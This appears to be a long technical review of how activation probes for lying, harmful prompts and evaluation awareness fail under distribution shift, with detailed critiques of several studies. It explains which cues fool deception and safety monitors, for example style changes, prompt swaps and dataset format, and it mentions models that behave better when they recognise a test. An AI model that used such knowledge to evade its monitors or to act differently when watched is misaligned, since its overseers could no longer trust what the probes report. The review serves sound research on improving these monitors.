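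They also tested whether irrelevant features caused the drop. For three tasks, they took the eight most useful features and had OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance, using automatically written descriptions. Removing the less relevant ones raised the AUROC on altered prompts by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. So most of the loss came from features that were relevant but too narrow, like a "living room" feature that works mainly in English. Logistic regression on raw activations may do better because it can combine many weaker cues, some of which still work after translation.

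This experiment only compares two methods under a shift, so it doesn't show that logistic regression is robust in general. Eight datasets with three kinds of alteration are also too few to establish which alterations do the most harm.

### Lies in the style of a pirate

Changing only the style of a model's answers can apparently ruin an almost perfect probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. For the training set, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. A logistic regression on the activation of the answer's last token separated the honest answers from the false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

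Kumar then generated new answers by adding a style instruction to the system prompt, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." Each of the eight styles had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. The average AUROC across the styles was 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for the 4-billion, 0.61 for the 12-billion and 0.49 for the largest. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite more of the cues the probe had learned.

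Kumar proposed adding answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training set. The new probe for the largest model averaged 0.983 on the other four styles. Kumar presents this as a recovery from 0.485, but the second experiment also changed the layer from 27 to 34. The next table separates the effect of the added training styles from the effect of the layer, for the styles that were never in the training set.

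| Style | Layer 27, no added styles | Layer 34, no added styles | Layer 34, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement came before the training set changed. The added styles raised the mean by 0.06, and nearly all of that came from the Shakespearean and sarcastic answers. This is still a useful gain, especially since the probe wasn't trained on either style. But Kumar didn't test the added styles at layer 27, so the results don't show that they would improve a probe whose performance had fallen to chance.

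If the layer explains the difference, the choice of layer mattered far more than the training data. Both layers gave nearly perfect results on plain answers, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. Stacey and colleagues found something similar when they moved probes from the middle layer to the last one. The difference may have another cause, however. The original probe for the 4-billion-parameter model also scored 0.54 on robotic answers in one experiment and 0.99 in the other, and Kumar does not explain why.

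The results also weaken the claim that larger models are more fragile. On the four unseen styles in the second experiment, the original probes averaged 0.916 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.921 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

These probes may not detect lies at all. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive still contained the right answer, because the model had failed to lie. For both model sizes that Kumar checked, the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as it separated successful ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The probe seems to detect that the model has been told to deceive. That may also be useful to a developer, but then the recovery on new styles is evidence that the probe can detect the instruction, and it may not carry over to a model that lies without being told to.

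Changing the kind of deception reduced the probe's performance more than changing the style did. Kumar tested the 27-billion-parameter model's probe on two other datasets, where it scored 0.46 on deception in role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

### The same answers after a different prompt

Truth probes often use text that the monitored model would not have written, because a researcher can insert any answer and run the model on it. To study the effect, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Each model answered factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role that rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an assistant,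 even when it fits the role. Someone who wants to know what the role "believes" would label the answers differently.

In the original conversations, true answers always follow the assistant prompt and false ones always follow a role prompt, so a probe could label every answer correctly from the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also inserted both answers after the role prompt, where only the false answer is on-policy text.

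A flat-earther prompt also reverses the links between truth and probability and between truth and obedience. In the original conversations, true answers had an average log-likelihood of −1.68, compared with −3.35 for false ones, and the true answer was the more probable of the two in 83% of pairs. After the flat-earther prompt, a true statement about the globe is the less probable answer and disobeys the instruction to play the role. A probe that had learned to detect probable or obedient answers would now score the lies higher than the true answers.

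The table gives AUROC for five of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The first four follow earlier work, and the last is new. The final column comes from a separate test, in which the system prompt requires a format such as square brackets. The true answer breaks this rule and the false one follows it, so for 7 + 6 the probe has to score "(13)" above "[11]".

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role prompt | Both after the assistant prompt | Format test |
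|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

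A probe can work well on text the model didn't write if the cues it relies on still indicate the correct label. When the true and false answers both followed the assistant prompt, the false ones were inserted text, yet most probes did better than when both followed the role prompt. The ten probes in the comparison averaged 0.80 after the assistant prompt and 0.68 after the role prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures to likelihood, obedience and the lack of a difference between prompts. Obedience is a strong cue for the Llama probes. Eight of the nine probes that followed earlier work scored below 0.4 on the format test, and the ninth ranked answers backwards in the original conversations. But a bad result on the format test didn't predict which probes would fail on the role prompts. The third and fourth probes in the table scored lowest on the format test, yet their scores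 barely dropped when both answers followed the role prompt.

Those two probes were also both trained on data in which the true and false answers followed the same prompt, so the prompt did not reveal the label. Four of the other earlier probes were trained on data in which an instruction or a scenario in the prompt largely determined the label, and they lost between 0.10 and 0.57. The pattern is imperfect, since on Gemma 4 31B the probe trained on true and false statements in a chat fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt held up on all three models.

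The new probe gives more direct evidence, because von Klinski and colleagues deliberately changed its training data. They added questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No", inserted both possible answers, and labelled them by the facts. In these examples, the true answer goes against the instruction and is improbable. The addition raised the AUROC after role prompts from 0.885 to 0.976 and the format score from 0.105 to 1.000. It worked equally well without chemical symbols, an extra subject that the main version had included with the new questions.

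The perfect format score is unsurprising, since the added questions also put truth and obedience in conflict. The role-play result is more impressive because the training data contained no such roles. After role prompts, the probe scored 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.99 on Gemma 4 31B. It scored lowest on fictional roles, including 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3.

A good part of the improvement over older methods came simply from changing which token the probe reads. A probe trained on bare factual statements scored 0.63 in the original conversations when it read the last token of the answer. With the same training data, it scored 0.90 when it read the special token that marks the end of the model's turn.

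On Gemma 4, the probe that used the question "Did you lie?" was perfect in the original conversations and nearly perfect on the format test and two others, one for likelihood and one for the beliefs of a role. But its score fell to 0.17 when both answers followed the role prompt. None of the cues that von Klinski and colleagues tested individually can explain this drop, so other cues must be involved.

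All these conversations had a single question and answer. Lampinen and colleagues tried a similar remedy, adding "opposite day" examples to the training set, but their probe still reversed during some longer conversations. The new probe might do better in longer conversations, but its success on one-line answers is no reason to assume it will.

### What separates the failures from the successes?

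The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by about 0.08 on average on texts with new authors, new topics and eight times the length. The "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC fell by 0.57 on Llama when the answers stayed the same and only the prompt before some of them changed. A developer who compared the texts by length or vocabulary would have expected a larger drop for the high-stakes probe.

Differences in training data may explain these results. McKenzie and colleagues gave the two messages in each pair the same tone, language and intended length, so none of these could help the probe predict the label. The probe was therefore unlikely to depend on them when they changed in the test data. In much of the deception data, the prompt predicted the label very well, but the tests removed or reversed that link. The experiment with instructions to answer wrongly supports this explanation, because adding examples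 that break the link restored most of the lost performance.

The difference between the concepts could matter as much as the difference in training data. The stakes of a message are often visible in its subject and wording, whereas the truth of an answer depends on facts outside the text, so probes for truth may have to rely on weaker signals that are easier to disturb. No experiment here trained probes for both concepts on equally well-balanced data, so the effects of the data and the concept are hard to separate.

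Variety in the training set isn't always enough either. Stacey and colleagues trained on a mix of nine datasets and still got almost no useful ranking of long answers from a tenth dataset. Adding sources helps only if they break the misleading link between truth and another property. For example, if the true answers are also the obedient ones in all nine datasets, a probe can learn to detect obedience instead of truth.

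## When has a probe only learned to recognise the dataset?

If every positive example comes from one dataset and every negative from another, a probe can reach perfect accuracy by recognising the dataset. Format, length, vocabulary and author then predict the label as well as the property does, and testing on more texts from the same two datasets can't show which of these cues the probe uses. To find out, researchers need to test the probe on texts whose source and label disagree. Some instead try to remove the effect of source or length afterwards, but this can also remove the signal of the property they want to detect.

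### Why held-out accuracy looks the same

Suppose all the harmful prompts come from dataset A and all the harmless ones from dataset B. A probe that detects harm and a probe that detects dataset A then give the same label to every prompt from these datasets, however many the developer collects. Their labels would differ only on harmless prompts from A and harmful prompts from B, which the developer doesn't have.

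Training favours whichever difference is larger. Let harm shift the activation by 1 along a direction u, and let coming from A instead of B shift it by 3 along a direction v at right angles to u. The difference of class means is then w = u + 3v. With the boundary halfway between the two classes, the probe gives these scores:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +5 | −4 |
| Harmless | +4 | −5 |

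The training and test sets contain only the texts that score +5 and −5. In deployment, the probe would flag harmless text that resembles A and miss harmful text that resembles B. No threshold can fix this, because the probe scores that harmless text higher than the harmful text.

### Harmful prompts from one place, harmless ones from another

Detectors of malicious prompts often learn only to recognise the dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models. The harmless prompts came from general collections such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones came from safety benchmarks. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

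The classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from other benchmarks. The one for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on Alpaca and the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts. It flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another instruction set, but only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, so at that threshold it did worse than random flagging. This is possibly because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while HarmBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions.

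Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. The classifiers' accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The held-out test was therefore too easy to distinguish a probe for harm from a classifier based on word frequencies, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

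Rewritten prompts give more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17%. The phrasing typical of malicious datasets was therefore enough to trigger most of the flags. However, these error rates were measured at a fixed threshold, so the bomb prompt may still have scored higher than the bread prompt. If it did, the probes had learned something about harm as well as phrasing.

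### Reasoning mode or benchmark?

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) try to show that a probe with perfect accuracy had learned only format. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and gave every question from the same benchmark the same "reasoning mode" label: deductive (applying rules) for LogiQA 2.0, inductive (generalising from patterns) for ARC-Challenge, and abductive (choosing the best explanation) for αNLI. A logistic regression on the last input token's activation at layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B predicted these labels with 100% accuracy.

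Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each activation from three features: the question's source, its number of answer options, and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on the residuals. The new probe was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

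That conclusion doesn't follow, because in this dataset the source and the reasoning label are the same variable. Let m_k be the mean activation for questions from benchmark k. An ordinary regression on source predicts m_k for each of those questions, so the residual is

r = x − m_k,

which averages zero within each benchmark and therefore within each reasoning mode. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a concept from activations, covers exactly this case: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean. The proof that equal means defeat the classifier is short. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if each activation were replaced by its class mean. When the means are equal, that replacement makes all inputs identical, and a constant guess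 is the best the classifier can do.

The accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance whatever the model represents. If the class means were 5 units apart, the regression would subtract those 5 units whether they came purely from reasoning or purely from wording. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates and so leaves a small part of the difference, but this hardly affects the argument. The number of options adds nothing to the regression because it is fixed within each benchmark, and only response length varies.

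Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the effect of source may also remove real signal. They suggest correcting only for option count and response length, but leave this to future work. That test would also be inconclusive, because any separation that survived it could still come from subject matter or vocabulary. LogiQA and ARC both have four options per question, and a probe still separated them almost perfectly.

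The paper's better argument is that ARC questions may need a mixture of reasoning types, so a probe for reasoning mode should sometimes disagree with a label based on the benchmark. This probe never disagreed, which is good evidence that it detects the source. The result doesn't show whether the model also represents reasoning mode, since it might do so in a direction that wasn't needed to predict the labels.

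Two other experiments were meant to show that the model reasons in the same way on all three benchmarks:

- Sahoo and colleagues compared each written answer with a description of each reasoning type. The closest description matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, which they describe as near random. But with 750 answers, guessing has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the match is about five standard errors above chance. The topic of the question might explain it.
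- They added the difference between two class means to the activations while the model answered questions it had previously got wrong. This recovered 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% accuracy for one of the checks, a classifier given only the number of answer options. αNLI questions have two options and those in the other two benchmarks have four, so the classifier should identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two benchmarks, which would give 66.7% accuracy. The lower figure suggests an error in how they encoded or fitted this feature.

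The study shows that its data can't be used to distinguish reasoning mode from source. That requires new data, and Sahoo and colleagues propose using either questions of all three types in one shared format or different types of reasoning within a single benchmark.

### Evaluation or exam format?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave better during them. Researchers have looked for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts, which differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) collected texts whose format does not match their label.

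Devbunova crossed the two properties to make four sets:

- Benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K were the structured evaluation prompts.
- The opening prompts of ShareGPT conversations, which are real chats with a language model, were the casual deployment prompts.
- The first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations, stood in for casual evaluation prompts.
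- The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT prompts as multiple-choice or structured word problems. These were the structured deployment prompts.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chats 113, so Devbunova used histogram matching to give these two sets similar lengths, with 1,076 prompts in each. She then trained logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Standard training used only the benchmark questions and the ordinary chats, while paired training used all four sets. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

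| Test set | Intended label | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions matched the prompts' format almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because it hardly differed between the two training sets. Formal language doesn't explain it either, since the probe classified almost none of the chats as evaluation after DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten them in an academic tone without changing their structure. Results were similar at the other layers, where the standard probe classified more than 94% of the prompts rewritten in the evaluation format as evaluation.

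Small mistakes in the rewriting changed the result considerably. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some early versions, and the standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94% or 95%.

Devbunova concludes that paired training lets the probe learn the underlying context. The evidence is weaker here, because paired training separates the label from format but not from source. The training and test data are random parts of the same four datasets, and in both, every MuTual prompt is labelled evaluation and every ShareGPT prompt is labelled deployment. A probe can therefore get these results by recognising the individual datasets. It could also use length, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and the rewritten chats are longer.

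The labels are also debatable. The first line of a dialogue, shown alone, gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so the paired probe's 100% on MuTual looks more like recognition of a dataset than awareness of evaluation. However, a chat prompt turned into a multiple-choice question does look like an exam. The standard probe's output may be reasonable given what the text shows, but the intended label depends on where the text came from.

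Another of Devbunova's results supports the same conclusion. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. She concludes that such probes aren't general safety monitors. But these are evaluation prompts in a format unlike MMLU's, and a probe that had learned to recognise evaluation should have flagged at least some of them.

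*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matches its examples more closely. It builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in the same style and at the same length, but one presents it as a test and the other as a request for help. The probe therefore can't use a prompt's source to predict its label. It can still use explicit words such as "benchmark", so it may detect mentions of testing and miss a test that isn't described as one. The four test datasets are separate from the pairs, but they include both WildChat, a set of real conversations, and the maths benchmark GSM8K. If a probe scores these two differently, the cause could again be format.

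*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses single sentences matched for length and format. The positives are the first sentences in which a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, and the negatives come from reasoning that never mentions it. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), one language model wrote all the examples from the same prompt, in pairs with the same sentence structure, so a probe should not be able to infer the label from the author or the structure.

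### Removing a length direction

When new data aren't available, a researcher can try to remove a confound from the activations, as Pradhan and Goley (2026) did for length in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Their models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a figure and one describes its method. They used a difference-of-means probe to distinguish appropriate methods from specious ones, which use technical jargon that doesn't fit the task. They trained the probe on one of three fields (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested it on another.

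Prompts with specious methods were shorter in all three fields, by 5 tokens in venture capital, 26 in marketing and 41 in public health. A length-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.485, 0.853 and 0.939 respectively, and 0.81 for the three together. The probe might therefore transfer between fields only because specious prompts are shorter in each one.

Pradhan and Goley fitted a linear regression that predicts prompt length from the activation. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v, and they removed this direction from each activation:

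x′ = x − (v·x)v.

They repeated the analysis for jargon density, the share of a message's words that appear on a list of 39 technical terms. The table gives the AUROC at layer 8 of OLMo 3.1 32B.

| Trained on → tested on | Original | Length direction removed | Jargon direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital → marketing | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Venture capital → public health | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
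| Marketing → venture capital | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Marketing → public health | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Public health → venture capital | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Public health → marketing | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Removing the length direction lowered the mean from 0.92 to 0.79, still well above chance. Pradhan and Goley infer that the probe uses substantial information beyond length. That is plausible, but 0.79 may overstate or understate how well the probe performs without length information, because the correction can remove too little or too much.

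Projecting out the length direction removes too much if that direction overlaps with the method direction. If the cosine between them is c, the projection removes a share c² of the method direction's squared norm. Some overlap is likely here even if the model represents length and method separately. The short prompts are the specious ones, so anything that indicates a specious method also helps predict length, and the regression will give it some weight.

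The results for venture capital suggest that removing the length direction also removes real signal. Length barely predicts the label in that field, so using it would have helped a probe trained there very little. Yet removing the length direction lowered that probe's AUROC by 0.18 on marketing and 0.21 on public health, about as much as for the probes trained on the other fields. The original probe might instead have overlapped with the length direction by chance, but that seems less likely.

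The correction removes too little if the activations represent length nonlinearly or along several directions. This is a real possibility, because Merzouk and colleagues' length probes transferred unevenly.

Pradhan and Goley make a stronger argument using jargon density, and it needs no projection. Specious messages contain more jargon than appropriate ones in venture capital and marketing, but less in public health. A classifier that uses only density therefore ranks the messages backwards in four of the six transfers, and its mean AUROC is 0.33. Density can't explain why the probe transfers in the same direction every time. The same argument can't rule out length, because specious messages are shorter in every field.

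Removing the jargon direction raised the mean AUROC for another model, Qwen 32B, from 0.83 to 0.93. It lowered OLMo's mean only slightly, but individual transfers changed much more, with one falling from 0.98 to 0.66 and another rising from 0.83 to 1.00. It helps explain these swings that each field has little more than one template for each kind of message, with names and other details varied. Although the templates can produce thousands of prompts, there are too few of them to estimate reliably how the probe handles new descriptions of methods.

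### Padding the shorter prompts

A researcher can also make the prompts themselves equal in length. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to tell honest answers from lies that small models gave when instructed to play a role. The instructions made the lie prompts longer, averaging 72.9 tokens compared with 42.8 for the honest prompts. Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched.

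In one test, a probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers in English had to detect lies about capital cities in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Its AUROC was 1.000 in every language, before and after padding.

In another experiment, a probe trained on one family of models was tested on detecting lies in another family. Different models' activations aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of 48 fixed prompts. Without padding, the six pairings of training and test family averaged 0.933. With padding, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3, the third family, collapsed or reversed. The probe trained on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.96 to almost 0 on Phi-3.

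An AUROC near 0 means the probe still separates the two classes but ranks nearly all honest prompts above the lies. Losing only a length cue would leave an AUROC of about 0.5. The filler must have changed Phi-3's activations in some other way, and it greatly increased the distance between that model's honest and deceptive prompts (0.35, compared with about 0.10 for the other models). Nyoma says the experiment can't distinguish a length confound from an artefact of the padding, and treats Phi-3 as unresolved.

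The good results have the same weakness. Padding rules out token count as the cue, but only honest prompts contain filler, so its presence predicts the label perfectly. The role-play instructions also remain in every lie prompt and in no honest one, so a probe could detect them instead of the lie. Nyoma tested this separately by training on role-play lies and testing on a bluffing game, or the reverse. The mean AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. That is better evidence that the probe had learned more than one template, although both kinds of prompt still tell the model to deceive.

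AUROC can also stay perfect when length explains part of the difference between two groups. In a related experiment, Nyoma measured how hard a prompt's activations are to compress into a few directions. This measure averaged 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for lies. Padding the honest prompts raised their average to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap, but the AUROC stayed at 1.000 because the two groups still didn't overlap. The averages show the change, so they are worth reporting next to the AUROC.

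Projection can delete part of the property being probed from the activations. Padding adds filler to the text, which can change the activation of every token after it. Adding filler to both classes, in amounts unrelated to the label, would at least keep its presence from revealing the label.

### Can the probe beat a classifier that only reads the text?

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples as the probe, but using the words instead of the model's activations. If it does as well as the probe, the comparison doesn't show that the probe has learned anything deeper than vocabulary or phrasing. If the probe does much better, it must use information that the baseline's features don't capture. The result depends on how strong the baseline is, because the model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe.

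The probes in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) pass this test. They are logistic regressions trained to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it asks for a change in an external system, such as a booking. These three yes/no properties define eight classes.

Half of the 1,600 training requests came from scenario families. Each family has eight requests about the same situation, one for each class, so the topic doesn't reveal the label. All eight stay in the same split, and five of the 25 subject areas appear only in the test set. The text-only baselines were a bag of words (counts of words and word pairs), a version that adds short character sequences, and E5, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector.

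On the main test set of 920 requests, probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted all three properties correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The baselines did so for 83.3% to 86.0%, so most of the probes' success could come from wording alone.

A second test set contained 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live stock, but the answer is already in the request. Von Klinski and colleagues applied the same principle in their tests that set truth against likelihood and obedience. On the 220 misleading requests, the probes were right on all three properties for 58.2% to 62.3% of requests, compared with 35.9% to 38.6% for the baselines. The next table breaks down the results for Llama 3.1 8B. For the misleading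 requests, each of the first three rows covers only those whose wording misleads about that row's property.

| Property | Probe, main test | Probe, misleading requests | Best baseline, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Needs processing | 97.3% | 67.1% | 55.7% |
| Asks for a change | 99.2% | 97.3% | 79.5% |
| All three correct | 94.0% | 60.5% | 38.6% |

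The probe clearly uses information that the baselines can't detect, but wording still affects it. Its error rate on the first two properties rose from about 3% to between 27% and 33%, and its lead on outside information is only 6 of 77 requests. It did best on requests for a change, which Choo and colleagues define by the literal verbs in the request, so this label depends more directly on wording than the other two. Still, the baselines made many more mistakes on it than the probe did, perhaps because they can't distinguish a verb that gives a command from one that appears in a title or a description.

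E5 is also much smaller than the models the probes read, so a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, but Choo and colleagues finalised the set before testing anything on it, so they didn't choose requests because the baselines failed on them.

In the other half of the training data, which comes from benchmarks, a text's source still predicts its label, as Choo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, questions that need neither outside information nor processing came from TriviaQA, and arithmetic problems came from GSM8K. To measure how much this affects the probe, researchers could train one probe on only the scenario families and another on only the benchmark half, then test both on the misleading requests.

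## How can a shift be measured before the probe is used?

A developer doesn't need labels to measure how much deployment texts differ from training texts, but the size of the difference doesn't show whether the probe will still work. Testing that requires labelled deployment texts. About 200 are enough to detect a large drop in AUROC, while estimating a false positive rate near 1% takes well over a thousand.

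### Comparing the texts

The simplest check is a histogram of token counts for each set, using the monitored model's tokenizer. Bins that double in width suit lengths from tens of tokens to a million. The share of deployment texts longer than the longest training text is more informative than the mean length. For example, if 99% of deployment texts have 200 tokens and 1% have 500,000, the mean is 5,198, which is far from both lengths.

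The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares vocabulary. If P(t) is the share of token t in the deployment texts and Q(t) its share in the training texts, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t)·ln(P(t)/Q(t)).

The formula for Kullback–Leibler divergence, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback–Leibler information*, goes back to a 1951 paper by Kullback and Leibler. Suppose texts contain only the words "please" and "patient", each making up half of the training text, while deployment text is 10% "please" and 90% "patient". The divergence of the deployment text from the training text is 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. Swapping the two sets gives 0.51, so a developer has to state which direction was used.

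If a deployment token never occurs in training, the divergence is infinite, so developers usually add a small count to every token. Random sampling also increases the measured divergence. With 10,000 possible tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens has an expected divergence from its own source of about 9,999/200,000, or 0.05. Comparing two random halves of the training set shows how much of a measured divergence is noise.

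KL divergence on single tokens ignores word order, but perplexity doesn't. If the model gives the j-th of n tokens the probability p_j, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(1/n)·Σ_j ln p_j).

Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4, the same as two tokens with probability 1/4 each. Later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict, so it makes sense to compare texts of similar length. Comparing whole distributions of perplexity is also safer than comparing averages, because a mix of very predictable and very unpredictable texts can have the same average as the training set.

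### Comparing the activations

The next three measures use the activations that the probe reads, pooled in the same way.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier to tell two samples apart. To test for a shift before using a probe, the developer labels training activations 0 and an equal number of deployment activations 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy on n held-out activations is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With n = 200, an accuracy above 55.8% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the test has an 89% chance of detecting the shift, according to their formula for its power.

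The texts that the classifier identifies most confidently show what has changed. But when the two sets come from different sources, accuracy is often close to 100%, as it was for the probe that separated three reasoning benchmarks. The test then can't distinguish a moderate shift from a huge one.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has no such ceiling at perfect separation. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class can have between the two distributions. For the classes they use, its square is

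MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent training activations, y and y′ are independent deployment activations, and k measures similarity. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD is therefore large when activations resemble others from their own set much more than those from the other set.

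Suppose each activation is a single number, with values of 0 and 1 in training and 3 and 4 in deployment, and σ = 1. The similarity is 0.61 within each set and averages 0.04 between them, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.08 ≈ 1.13. This unbiased estimate leaves out comparisons of an activation with itself, so it can be slightly negative when the distributions are the same. A developer can shuffle the set labels and recompute the estimate many times to find how large a value chance would produce. The result depends on σ, which developers often set to the median distance between activations.

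Both of these methods compare whole sets. The Mahalanobis distance, from Mahalanobis's *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics* (1936), can also show how unusual a single text is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to neural networks. They compute the mean μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and then take the distance to the nearest class:

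D²(x) = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

The inverse covariance scales the difference in each direction relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. If two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 in the first gives a distance of 5, while the same difference in the second gives 0.5.

Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on an image network trained on everyday objects. At a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the distance rejected 54.5% of pictures of house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the network's own confidence. Combining several layers and slightly altering the input raised the distance's rejection rate to 96.4%. The method assumes that activations in each class follow a normal distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that large differences in the lengths of the activation vectors violate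 this assumption, and that scaling every vector to length 1 improved detection across 44 image models. The distance also requires the inverse of a covariance matrix. For language model activations with 8,192 entries, a matrix estimated from 1,000 texts has no inverse, so a developer must first reduce the number of dimensions or regularise the matrix.

### Why a large distance may do no harm

If a shift moves a pooled activation by Δ, the score of a linear probe changes by w·Δ. For example, if w = (2, 0, 0), shifting every activation by (0, 30, 40) changes no score, even though the shift is 50 units long and all three measures could detect it easily. A shift of (1, 0, 0) is one unit long but raises every score by 2. An attention-weighted probe is also sensitive to movement along q, the vector that sets the token weights.

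If text length or source was a confound in training, the probe's weight vector w points partly along the shift that a change in length or source causes. That shift can therefore have a larger share of its length along w than a random shift would, which in 8,192 dimensions is typically only about 1/90.

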